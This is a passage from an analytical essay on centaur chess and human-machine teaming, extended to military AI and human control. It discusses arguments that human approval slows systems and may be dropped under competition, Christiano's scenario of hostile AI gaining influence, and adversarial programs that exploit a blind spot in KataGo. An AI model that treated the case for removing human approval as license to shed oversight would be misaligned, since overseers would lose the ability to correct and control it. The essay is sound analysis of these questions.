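Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. The Freestyle Battle took place nine years after the first PAL/CSS tournament in 2005 and 16 years after Kasparov's 1998 match in León. The Ultimate Challenge took place 19 years after that match. Counting from 1998 includes seven years for which there is little evidence, since no engine played alone at León.

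The end of the teams' advantage is harder to date. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had stressed the importance of centaur chess, already found it difficult in 2013 to see any major advantage for teams, but Kasparov still believed in 2017 that a team with the right operator could beat the best engines. When Regan added engines from the five years after 2008 to his comparison of move quality, the old freestyle entries and the engines had nearly the same average error (*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*). For timed games, the evidence suggests that teams had a small lead in 2014 and no visible lead by 2017. In correspondence chess, Edwards's account implies that their lead lasted until about 2021.

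Large open tournaments became rare in the years when they would have settled whether a person still improved an engine's play. Gwern argued that the centaur era would have been even shorter if such tournaments had continued, or if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. InfinityChess itself later suspended its service, according to a note by its administrator in the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC*. Measuring the human contribution cleanly would have required thousands of games from unbalanced positions, played by the same engine on the same hardware with and without a person.

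Gwern also argued that the human had become a liability. The tournament record supports a weaker claim, that the human contribution shrank until it no longer showed in the results. No one has measured whether it then turned negative in top-level play, or by how much.

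## Three views of what chess shows about human control

By 2017 human-engine teams had no visible advantage in timed chess, but writers on work and warfare kept citing the 2005 freestyle tournament as a model for the future. Others drew the opposite lesson from what had happened since the tournament.

Some of these writers hold that a person remains useful to a machine if the two work together well. Others hold that this phase is short and that people then make the machine perform worse. A third group separates skill from authority, arguing that people can set aims and limits for machines that outplay them. Few of the writers fit just one group, and some have changed their minds.

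### A useful place beside the machine

Garry Kasparov's case starts from the León match, where he and Veselin Topalov each played with an engine and tied 3–3. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the engines had protected both players from tactical blunders, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. This let the players concentrate on strategy, and he thought it made human creativity matter even more.

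Kasparov drew a lesson from ZackS, the two amateurs who won a freestyle chess tournament in 2005. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He used "process" to mean the way the amateurs "coached" their engines to look deeply into chosen positions.

The two comparisons need different evidence. Krakowski and colleagues support the one between teams, having found that ordinary chess skill stopped predicting success once engines took part. The one between a team and an engine holds only while the engine makes mistakes that a well-organised amateur can find. Kasparov nevertheless told Communications of the ACM that the whole formula was valid in every field of human-machine cooperation. His example was online translation, in which machines might improve from 80% accuracy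 to 95% but would never reach 100%, leaving the last few points to people. This assumes that people can tell which 5% is wrong, which became very difficult in chess.

In *Average Is Over* (2013), Tyler Cowen predicted that people whose skills complement intelligent machines would prosper while others' pay stagnated. He used freestyle chess as a preview of how the first group would work.

Cowen's book then influenced the Pentagon. Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, was promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to strengthen American deterrence. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) quotes him saying that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". According to Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015), he answered worries about killer robots with the example of freestyle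 chess, in which the computer runs through the possibilities and presents them to a person to use. *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College* reports that he cited Cowen for the claim that a person and a machine together always beat a machine. Chess results never supported "always", since even the centaurs of 2014 drew most of their games against pure engines.

Work also had reasons that did not depend on chess. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) reports his argument that automated systems run on algorithms based on old data, whereas a thinking adversary changes strategy all the time. A person might notice the change first. In the same article, Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, said rivals would struggle to copy the approach because, although anyone can copy software, better people, training and doctrine are hard to replicate.

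Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, wrote that teams of people and machines were already the strongest chess players and predicted that they would be the strongest in war too. He developed the idea in a 2016 article, *Centaur Warfighting*. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), who dispute his conclusion in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, summarise the reasoning that machines are better at integrating large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better at deciding in complex and unexpected circumstances, and above all at moral judgment.

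Scharre's model is an American system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds with a radar-controlled gun. It can find and destroy targets by itself, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. The operator only has to say yes or no, a much narrower job than a centaur chess player's, who picks among moves. The operator can still contribute information the machine lacks, such as where a friendly aircraft is. Chess has no equivalent, since both players and both engines see the whole board.

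The main objection is that the part of the argument about chess no longer holds, and Scharre accepts it. In U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded debate with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, he said that the person no longer adds any value in chess and "just gets in the way". Some military writers still use the chess example. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* cites it as proof that people and machines together play better than either could alone.

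Kasparov had already conceded in his 2017 book, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, that machines will be better at chess for the rest of human history. He still saw a smaller role for people, whom he described in Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020) as shepherds who nudge a flock of algorithms in one direction or another and let them do the rest. He thought AlphaZero had learned to overvalue bishops against knights, so a person helping a rival engine could steer the game into positions where that error would matter. In medicine, he would rather give a powerful AI system to an experienced nurse than to a leading professor, because the nurse would know to add only a little, while the professor would challenge the machine.

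The AlphaZero idea is plausible, but Kasparov cited no game in which anyone had carried it out. The nurse example leaves the human little control, since a partner who seldom disagrees with the machine can seldom correct it. The human's remaining contribution is choosing the right machine for the task. That is easy in chess, where rating lists show which engine is strongest, but it could take skill in fields without such lists.

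Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, counts self-driving cars among AI's benefits because they are much safer than cars with human drivers. In these cars, nobody shares the decisions with the machine. He also says that authoritarian regimes will keep developing AI even if free societies stop. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, quotes him calling the machine an amplifier of good and bad and saying that the danger comes from bad actors.

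For defensive AI, the centaur model implies keeping a person in each decision and spending money on training, interfaces and procedure. Work, the Pentagon's chief advocate of centaurs, made an exception for the fastest attacks. He said in 2015 that a cyber attack, an electronic attack or a missile arriving at Mach 6 would require a learning machine that responds at once, because a person would have no time to intervene.

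Elsewhere, Work treated human control and performance as one goal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, he said that the Third Offset aimed to enhance and accelerate human control of forces, not replace it. Control and performance conflict only when human involvement makes the machine perform worse.

### A short phase, then a liability

Gwern Branwen thinks anyone could have foreseen what happened in chess. In the comment that avturchin reposted, Gwern argues that there was never any reason to expect engines to stop improving, so the centaur was bound to become a "net liability". Gwern also argues that Cowen and Kasparov encouraged complacency by presenting the centaur as a lasting arrangement.

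Gwern's other case is the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, after misjudging a position. If players as good as Lee could spot such errors, they might have improved the program's play. Gwern thinks any period when people could have helped lasted a year at most. When a later version played the champion Ke Jie in 2017, the best human players were far behind, and another version soon surpassed that one.

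One commenter objected that people cannot generalise so easily from games with limited options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from such games when they liked the result. That reply shows that they were inconsistent, but it does not answer the objection, because if chess is a poor guide to other fields, pessimists cannot rely on it either.

Scharre and Sparrow gave a better answer in their debate, noting that programs have also reached human or superhuman strength in poker and in the computer games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2, where players cannot see everything. Scharre pointed out that the AI in the computer games commands the same units as its human opponents, so it wins through better information processing and decisions, the functions that armies call command and control. These games still differ greatly from real conflict, because a program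 can play them millions of times under their exact rules. Sparrow and Henschke think that machines do not yet direct military operations better than people mainly because simulations represent weapons, units and terrain too poorly.

Dario Amodei applied the pattern to programming on a New York Times podcast in February 2026, saying that software was already in its centaur phase, that demand for engineers might even rise during this phase, and that it might be very short. His company, Anthropic, sells AI systems that write software, so he knows the subject well but also has a commercial interest in such systems appearing capable.

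### Machines that direct people

Gwern expects the person to become useless to the team. Sparrow and Henschke expect many people to stay in the team and take orders from the machine. They call such a team a minotaur because a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, whereas a centaur has a human head on a horse's body.

Their argument begins with an old and surprising finding in AI research, that machines are good at tasks people find intellectually hard, such as chess, and bad at tasks a child does without thinking, such as walking over rough ground or picking things up. Military planners have overlooked this weakness because of drones, which have little trouble moving through the air and don't need to handle objects. On land, robots struggle in mud, snow, forests and cities, and people still have to move and load guns, build defences and clear buildings. But software can combine satellite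 images, drone video and intercepted signals to identify and rank targets faster than any staff officer.

Civilian firms already divide work this way. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to ship, and handheld devices show workers what to collect and where to find it. The system stores goods wherever that saves time, so the workers could not find them without it. Truck drivers increasingly follow routes assigned by an algorithm, and sensors send data on their speed and driving to the same system.

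Sparrow and Henschke describe how an army can gradually put a machine in charge without deciding to, starting with a system that only advises. People tend to place too much trust in machines that have proved generally reliable, which psychologists call automation bias. The system also combines information from many sensors, so a soldier who disagrees with it usually has less information to go on. Eventually, overriding the system endangers the soldier's own comrades, and its advice becomes, in effect, an order. The two philosophers therefore suspect that Scharre's model centaur, the gun that waits for human authorisation, is already a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine.

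They conclude that minotaurs will defeat centaurs and outperform autonomous weapons fighting alone. Humans in a minotaur can therefore still contribute, because the machine needs them for physical work, even as their control shrinks. A centaur player who copies every engine move keeps control, but their contribution shrinks.

The evidence for all this is indirect: civilian examples, research on automation bias and a judgment that robots will improve more slowly than software. Nobody has tested a minotaur force against a centaur force. Sparrow and Henschke also acknowledge that the two types are exaggerated and that real teams will mix them.

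Sparrow and Henschke take seriously two ethical objections to letting machines command soldiers. A Kantian would say that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to their deaths as ends in themselves. A philosophical republican, who defines freedom as not being subject to arbitrary power, would say that a machine's commands are always arbitrary because it cannot take part in giving reasons. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They still feel that something would be wrong with giving a machine this authority, but they consider the case for it remarkably strong, since minotaurs (teams commanded by machines) would win battles and save friendly lives.

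### Competition and the pressure to remove people

Scharre answers that people choose how to use a technology. In the U.S. Army War College debate, he noted that China and the United States use facial recognition very differently. He also said that armed forces had been slow to adopt AI, which received about 1% of the Pentagon's budget at the time. Earlier in the debate, however, Sparrow had warned that once an adversary has adopted AI command and it works, rejecting it as dehumanising becomes hard. Scharre had accepted the difficulty. He said that a business that uses a technology badly goes bankrupt, but a country that neglects its defence could cease to exist.

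Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection: variation, some way for traits to carry over to later generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. He argues that they meet these conditions because competing companies and armies will copy the systems that serve them best and drop the others. If waiting for human approval slows systems down, those that wait will spread less, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

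Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States have had to take account of people's interests partly because they needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, states need people less, and voting and other ways of steering the state lose force. This could happen even if no AI system ever sought power. A government that replaced its soldiers with AI to defend its citizens better would also lose one of its reasons for listening to those citizens.

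Ordinary chess tournaments are a partial counterexample. They forbid engines because people wanted to watch people play, and Kasparov told Wired that machines have expanded interest in the game. The ban works because an arbiter can enforce it against both players. An attacker has accepted no such rule, so Sparrow and Henschke say the international community would have to consider banning minotaur teams, though they doubt that a ban is feasible.

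If these writers are right, a defensive AI that needs human approval for each action is at a disadvantage that grows as the machines improve. A defender could reduce the disadvantage by dropping the approval requirement or by persuading opponents to accept the same restriction. Sparrow would keep one limit in any case, which is that no country should start a war because a machine chose to. He admits that the argument for AI command in battle also supports letting a machine decide on a first strike.

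### Control without contribution

A person can keep authority over a machine without improving any of its decisions. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known argument that this might be enough. The term comes from a game theory proof about games such as Hex, in which players take turns placing stones and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then copy that strategy, so the second player cannot have one.

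Christiano asks what happens when some AI systems pursue aims hostile to people. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence must be flexible, so that the group can decide later how to use it. People do not need to think of the strategy themselves, because AI systems working for them can.

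Suppose hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group competes as effectively as the hostile AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 competitors can expect to end up with 1% of the influence. People can therefore expect to keep 99%. Similarly, a chess player who may use the opponent's engine on the same hardware should score half the points, however weak the player is.

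Christiano lists ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may be unable to build AI that is both loyal to them and as capable as hostile AI. The assumption could also fail even if both sides were equally skilled. For example, a hostile system could threaten to kill people, and they might have no equivalent threat because the system is less fragile than they are. In Hex, both players can place the same stones, but in a real conflict, a defender who refuses to harm civilians cannot copy every move of an attacker who is willing to.

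Much depends on whether loyalty and control reduce the people's resources once or slow their growth in every round. Starting from the same 99-to-1 division, if human oversight destroys 5% of the people's resources at the outset and both sides then grow equally fast, people still hold about 98.9% of the total. If instead the hostile side doubles its resources in every round while oversight limits the people's growth to a factor of 1.9, the ratio of the people's resources to the hostile side's falls by 5% a round, and the people's lead disappears after about 90 rounds.

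In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from studying existing technology. They argue that people can keep control of systems without approving every action, by auditing and monitoring them, restricting their access and building in fail-safes. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of tasks like these. For example, a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading after a steep fall. People set the threshold in advance, and it holds whether or not anyone on the exchange could outperform the trading programs.

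They also think chess is unusual, and in April 2025 they expected machines to leave people that far behind in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Their case for human control could hold even if this forecast is wrong, since a circuit breaker works without a skilled trader. Their discussion of arms races is less useful to a country facing attack because it explicitly excludes military AI.

The usual objection is that control becomes a formality when operators cannot judge the machine's choices, because they will approve them all, as Sparrow and Henschke suspect of the gun operators. Sparrow adds that people lose skills they stop using, so a country that handed command to machines might not be able to return to human generals if the machines began to lose. Advocates of control can answer that limits set beforehand do not require anyone to outthink the machine during the attack. This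 answer works for limits such as "fire only inside this area" or "shut down on this signal", but less well for decisions that nobody could have judged in advance.

Sparrow and Henschke themselves allow for human control at a higher level. A squad may take orders from a machine that human officers command. They presume that elected leaders would still set the objectives of an AI that directed a whole army. Kasparov made a similar distinction when he told Wired that people set goals and that machines can only look for ways to reach them.

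Under this approach, people would decide beforehand what a defensive AI protects, what it may never do, and who can stop it, while the machine would make the individual decisions at its own speed. Work's exception for missiles and cyber attacks fits this arrangement. The defender no longer needs a skilled person at the moment of attack, but does need a reliable machine, limits that an attacker cannot easily exploit, and enough resources for both.

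### Where the views part

The writers disagree about four questions of fact:

1. Can a person who is much weaker than a machine still improve its decisions? Kasparov thinks that knowing a machine's weaknesses can be enough. Gwern expects machines to outgrow the weaknesses that people can find.

2. Does the human contribution shrink in other fields as it did in chess? Gwern and Amodei expect it to, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception.

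3. How closely does defence against an autonomous opponent resemble chess? Work relied on human judgment against an adversary who keeps changing strategy, but gave it up where attacks come too fast. Christiano's argument also requires that the defender can do what the attacker does.

4. How much performance does human control cost, and does the cost grow as machines improve? A small, fixed cost would let a defender with more resources keep people in charge. If the cost grows with every generation of machines, the pressure that Hendrycks describes would eventually work against any defender who kept paying it.

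## Can a much weaker human still improve a strong machine?

Kasparov thinks a person can still make use of a machine's weaknesses, but Gwern doubts it. Whether a person can depends partly on their skill and partly on how often the machine makes mistakes, which they cannot influence.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an engine makes 100 decisions, of which 5 are mistakes. A person reviews them all and corrects half of the mistakes, but also misjudges 2% of the 95 good decisions and replaces them with bad ones. This fixes 2.5 mistakes and adds 1.9, so the team makes 4.4 mistakes, slightly fewer than the 5 the engine would make alone.

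If the engine improves to 0.5 mistakes per 100 decisions while the person stays as good as before, the person corrects 0.25 mistakes and introduces about 2 new ones. The team then makes about 2.2 mistakes, more than four times as many as the engine alone.

If the engine errs with probability e, and the person catches a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overrides a share w of its good decisions, the person helps only when

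e × c > (1 − e) × w

For the better engine, e × c is 0.0025, so w has to stay below 0.0025/0.995, or about 1 good decision wrongly overridden in 400. The table applies the same person to engines of different quality.

| Engine's mistakes per 100 decisions | Mended | Spoiled | Team's mistakes | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 1 in 18 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 1 in 38 |
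| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1 in 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 in 398 |

This person stops helping once the engine makes fewer than about 3.8 mistakes per 100 decisions. Below that rate, most overrides replace good decisions, just as most positive results in screening for a rare disease come from healthy people. When the engine makes 5 mistakes per 100 decisions, 57% of the person's overrides are improvements. At 0.5 mistakes, only 11% are, even though the person is just as good at spotting bad moves. Even someone who caught every one of the better engine's mistakes would do more harm than good if they spoiled more than 1 in 199 of its good decisions.

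Keeping the catch rate at one half also overstates the person's ability. As an engine improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and those that remain tend to be hard for anyone to spot. In the 2014 game in which Erdogan Günes missed a winning queen check, the point of the move became clear only about ten moves later. Strong moves can also look wrong, like the knight exchange that Naroditsky rejected in his match against Stockfish.

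The calculation changes if some mistakes are worse than others. With the better engine, the person spoils eight decisions for each one corrected, so overriding the engine helps only if the average corrected mistake would have done more than eight times as much harm as the average spoiled decision. A person who stepped in only to prevent disasters, and whose own errors were small, could therefore still help.

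A weaker human also helps more when they know which decisions to check. Suppose the engine could mark the 10 decisions in 100 it was least certain about, and these contained, on average, 0.4 of its 0.5 mistakes. A person who reviewed only those 10 would correct 0.2 mistakes and introduce about 0.19, which is roughly break-even. That result would depend mostly on the engine's ability to recognise its own doubtful decisions. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue similarly that a strong adviser that cannot tell when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence. Chess is well suited to testing this, because researchers can compare an engine's confidence with the quality of its moves. Yet none of the 24 studies of neural or self-taught systems in their survey examined how well such a system judges its own reasoning.

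These sums show how a person can become what Ciancarini and Pareschi call an "asymmetric error channel". The phrase describes a tendency, and whether a particular person does harm depends on e, c and w. Nobody has measured all three for centaur players, but researchers could estimate each one by having a much stronger engine evaluate every override in a large set of games.

### An experiment with simulated partners

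In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) replaced the human player with Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to predict the move a person would make. Using a program let them play a thousand games with each version of a team. The Maia they used was rated 1900, the level of a strong club player. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead; each proposed the move its network ranked first.

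When Maia and Leela proposed the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, another program, the "manager", chose between their moves. This split the centaur player's two tasks, proposing a move and deciding which move to trust, between Maia and the manager. The researchers could then change the manager without changing Maia or Leela.

In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong. Their opponent was Stockfish 11, limited to searching one half-move ahead. Shoresh and Loewenstein started the games from 500 opening positions, and the team played each position once as White and once as Black. The scores below are averages per game, and the last column converts them to an Elo lead over Maia playing alone.

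| Who chose the moves | Score | Approximate rating lead over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 | −35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 | 0 |
| Team, expert manager searching one half-move deep | 0.48 | +55 |
| Team, expert manager at its best | 0.50 | +70 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.54 | +100 |
| Team, oracle manager | 0.80 | +310 |

A manager that chose at random scored between the two partners, so switching between players with different styles neither ruined the team's plans nor helped by itself. All the other managers achieved synergy.

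The expert manager was Stockfish 14, which scored the two proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested it at search depths of 1, 3, 5 and 15 half-moves. If it had played its own moves at a depth of 15, it would have scored 0.94 against the opponent, which makes it more than 550 rating points stronger than Maia. As a manager, it gained the team at most about 70 points, and searching deeper than one half-move added little.

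Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", an expert's difficulty in allowing for what others do not know. Stockfish rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A sharp sacrifice may be the best move for a player who can find the next six accurate moves, but a bad one for a team that will make a mistake on the third. A manager that is too strong for its team will keep choosing sacrifices that the team cannot follow up correctly.

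The manager started training with no knowledge of chess. It chose between Maia's move and Leela's from the position alone, without receiving the moves themselves. The researchers recorded the positions in which the partners disagreed, played the game on from each of the two moves, and used the results to train the next version of the manager. The trained manager outscored the best expert by about four points in a hundred, a statistically significant difference.

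So knowing the partners helped more than knowing chess better than they did. The amateurs of ZackS had described the same thing in 2005, when they used thousands of engine games to learn which program to distrust in which kind of position.

Some knowledge of chess was still needed. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that the trained manager's network gave more weight to squares with pieces on them than to empty ones, and more to pieces under attack than to others, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. It gave no extra weight to the moves that Maia and Leela were about to propose. It had apparently learned enough chess to recognise the kinds of position in which each partner did well, but not to judge the moves themselves. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a person who knew no chess would probably fail as a centaur. This is consistent with Krakowski and colleagues' finding that ordinary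 chess skill did not predict success in centaur play, because all their players had some chess skill.

A person would struggle to copy the trained manager, however. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions it gave to Maia with those it gave to Leela on 15 measures that a chess player would understand, such as the number of pawn groups, the king's freedom and the moves available to each side. The differences were all small, and the largest were in the opponent's possible attacks and legal moves. The opponent had about 27 legal moves on average in positions given to Maia, and 32 or 33 in those given to Leela.

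A large network given only these measures still achieved synergy, scoring 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same partner every time. In a well-known experiment published in 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko found that computers were better at tactics and people at positional problems, especially those involving pawns. That rule of thumb would have been easy to use during a game, but the difference between Maia and Leela was not that simple.

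The oracle's score of 0.80 needs more caution than the others. The oracle had a copy of the opponent's program. At each disagreement it played both moves out to the end of the game, with the stronger partner making the team's later moves, and chose the move that led to the better result. Some of its advantage therefore came from knowing how the opponent would reply, which no player knows. The score still shows that a player of similar strength quite often proposes a better move than its partner, and that the practical managers found only part of these improvements. It does not show that Maia's human style mattered, because almost any second opinion might have helped and the researchers tested no team of two self-taught programs.

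### What happened when the partners were unequal

Shoresh and Loewenstein then left Maia unchanged and paired it with stronger and stronger versions of Leela, in three steps. At each step they also strengthened the opponent, so that Leela alone would still score about 0.5. The expert manager searched 15 half-moves deep throughout.

At the first step both practical managers still achieved synergy, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. At the next two steps neither achieved synergy, so a team that sometimes played Maia's move was no better than Leela alone. The 2017 centaurs were in roughly the same position relative to their engines. The oracle still achieved considerable synergy, even in the most unequal team.

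How often the managers chose the weaker partner helps explain this. Maia's useful moves had become rare, but the oracle's few choices of Maia still raised the score well above Leela's own. A manager that learns from examples trains on thousands of disagreements in which Leela was right and only a few in which Maia was, so it has few examples to learn from when Leela should be overridden. Leela's rare mistakes are also hard to pick out among its many good decisions.

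The oracle's result is encouraging for Kasparov's view because it shows that a weak partner's ideas still have value after the machine pulls ahead. But using those ideas requires picking out the good ones, and in the unequal teams even a strong engine searching 15 half-moves ahead failed to do so.

No real people took part in these experiments. Maia predicts a human player's move correctly a little over half the time, in positions with more than 30 legal moves on average. Other engines do worse, but Maia and a person would still differ on many moves. The researchers checked whether Maia still behaved like a person in the unfamiliar positions that a team with Leela reaches. It kept the human preference for captures, checks and castling, and was less inclined than Leela to play on the edges of the board. People are often reluctant to move a piece backwards, but Maia was no more reluctant than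 Leela.

A real centaur can also do much more than propose a move and pick between two. ZackS prepared openings, played lines forward on the board and compared several engines, so the experiment may understate what a good human team could add. In other ways the experiment favours the human side. The trained manager practised with the same partners and against the same opponent it later had in the test, while a person often works with an engine that its developers have just updated and plays against a stranger. Maia also never tires, whereas Naroditsky lost one of his games with Rybka because he was tired.

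### A blind spot in Go programs

Chess engines now make few mistakes that a person can exploit, but researchers found a large one in Go engines. Go players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. They capture a group of the opponent's stones by enclosing it so that it has no free points.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go engine that is far stronger than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Shoresh and Loewenstein note that people could easily beat this program, and they cite the experiment as evidence that even superhuman networks can have blind spots.

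The Elo formula cannot represent such a circle because it gives each player a single number. The ratings are a good guide to games in which both players try to play well, but they can fail badly when one player gives up on playing well in general and aims only at one weakness.

In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, while an ordinary amateur would notice the danger several moves earlier.

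The trick is simple enough for a person to carry out. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without computer help during play. Without it, Pelrine would have had no realistic chance.

Repairing the fault has proved hard. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three remedies: training on hand-made positions containing the trick, training over several rounds against newly found attacks, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some remedies stopped the attacks already known, but none held against a newly trained attacking program, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

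This is a real example of Kasparov's claim about weaknesses. Pelrine, who could never have outplayed KataGo in ordinary play, learned to exploit a fault that its makers struggled to remove. But a program found the fault, by playing KataGo a great many times, and Pelrine was KataGo's opponent rather than its partner.

Someone who had studied the trick could partner with KataGo, watch for rings, and override it when one appeared. This would achieve almost nothing in ordinary games, because such rings are rare when nobody is aiming for them, but it could decide most games against an attacker who always played for the ring. An opponent can therefore raise the machine's error rate. If an attacker could cause mistakes in 20 out of 100 decisions, the person from the earlier example would correct 10 of them and spoil 1.6 good ones.

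The benefit depends on the person already knowing about the fault. Someone who had never heard of the ring would have little reason to doubt KataGo, whose judgement is better than their own almost everywhere else.

### The Go match of July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones on the board before KataGo played its first. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) omits the handicap from its headline, though it is the condition that matters most.

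Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. An 18.5-point lead is large between players at this level. He had five hours to think, plus 30 seconds of overtime, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the organisers also stopped KataGo from calculating while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match from an online Go school, explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, and that the handicap and extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

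Shin lost the first game heavily. In the second, he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Yangcheng Evening News reports that his winning chances wavered in the middle of the game, and that he later said he had thought at one point that he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. In the third game, he avoided fights, built territory and won by 11.5 points.

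KataGo gained ground on Shin even in the games he won, while thinking for no more than 20 seconds a move. If he started each game about 18.5 points ahead, KataGo took back about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

It was still an achievement. ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) quotes the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which pointed out that KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals. It also cites the news agency Yonhap, which reported that few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win the match and many would have counted a single win as a success.

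Shin avoided fighting, where KataGo's advantage was greatest, and as far as the accounts of the games show, he did not use the ring trick. According to Yangcheng Evening News, professionals find fighting a program so uncomfortable because when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, they can be almost certain that it has already worked out the consequences. This affects both their nerve and their choice of strategy.

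A person reviewing KataGo's moves would have the same feeling about every odd-looking move, usually with good reason. That would reduce wrong overrides, but it would also discourage the person from stepping in on the rare occasions when the program had blundered. The match shows that a large enough head start can make up for a difference in skill, but nothing in it suggests that Shin could have improved KataGo's moves by working with it.

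### Learning from the machine

A person might also become more useful by learning from the machine. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of the world's best chess players ideas from AlphaZero (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2025).

The researchers looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that correspond to chess ideas. They compared these ideas with human games to remove the ones people already use, and they discarded any that could not be taught. Four elite grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the remaining ideas, and they performed better afterward than before.

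The experiment had four participants, so it can show that such a transfer is possible but not how much a player would usually gain. No one knows yet whether the grandmasters kept the ideas or used them in tournament games.

The grandmasters gained augmentation. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that this kind of study cannot establish synergy, because it measures how much a person has learned, and there is no obvious way to measure the machine alone on that. There is also little reason to expect synergy, because the ideas came from AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who has learned them would add little by bringing them to a team with AlphaZero. The ideas would be more useful alongside an engine that lacked them, but a team with both engines could also run both.

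The lessons might still help a person recognise good moves that look strange. That would lower w, the share of good decisions that the person spoils, which is the main source of harm once a machine is strong. A grandmaster who has learned why AlphaZero gives up a pawn for no visible reason might be less likely to overrule it. Nobody has tested whether the training has this effect, and a person who overrules the machine less often may also catch fewer of its mistakes.

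### When the person stops choosing moves

Ciancarini and Pareschi prefer to describe the history of centaur chess as a shift in where people help. Their "dynamic complementarity boundary" separates the tasks in which adding a person improves the result from those in which the stronger partner does at least as well alone. The boundary moves as machines improve, and it also depends on how the team divides the work and who has the final say. In chess, the useful human contribution has shifted from choosing moves towards selecting, configuring and supervising engines.

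This is a reasonable reading of the record, and it fits the opening preparation that gave the centaurs of 2014 most of their edge. But people may not keep the tasks that now fall to them. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment, a network that began with no knowledge of chess took over the job ZackS had done so well, deciding which partner to trust in which position. It did this better than an expert engine as long as the partners were about equal. The experiment didn't test a person in that role, so it is unknown whether a good human centaur would have done even better.

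There is little evidence on this overall. Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey centres on 84 chess studies, only seven of which evaluated synergy or complementarity between people and machines. None of the 28 that involved language models did. The survey's categories do not separate synergy from an improvement in the person's own performance, so fewer than seven studies may have compared a team with its better member.

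## Do people add less and less in other fields too?

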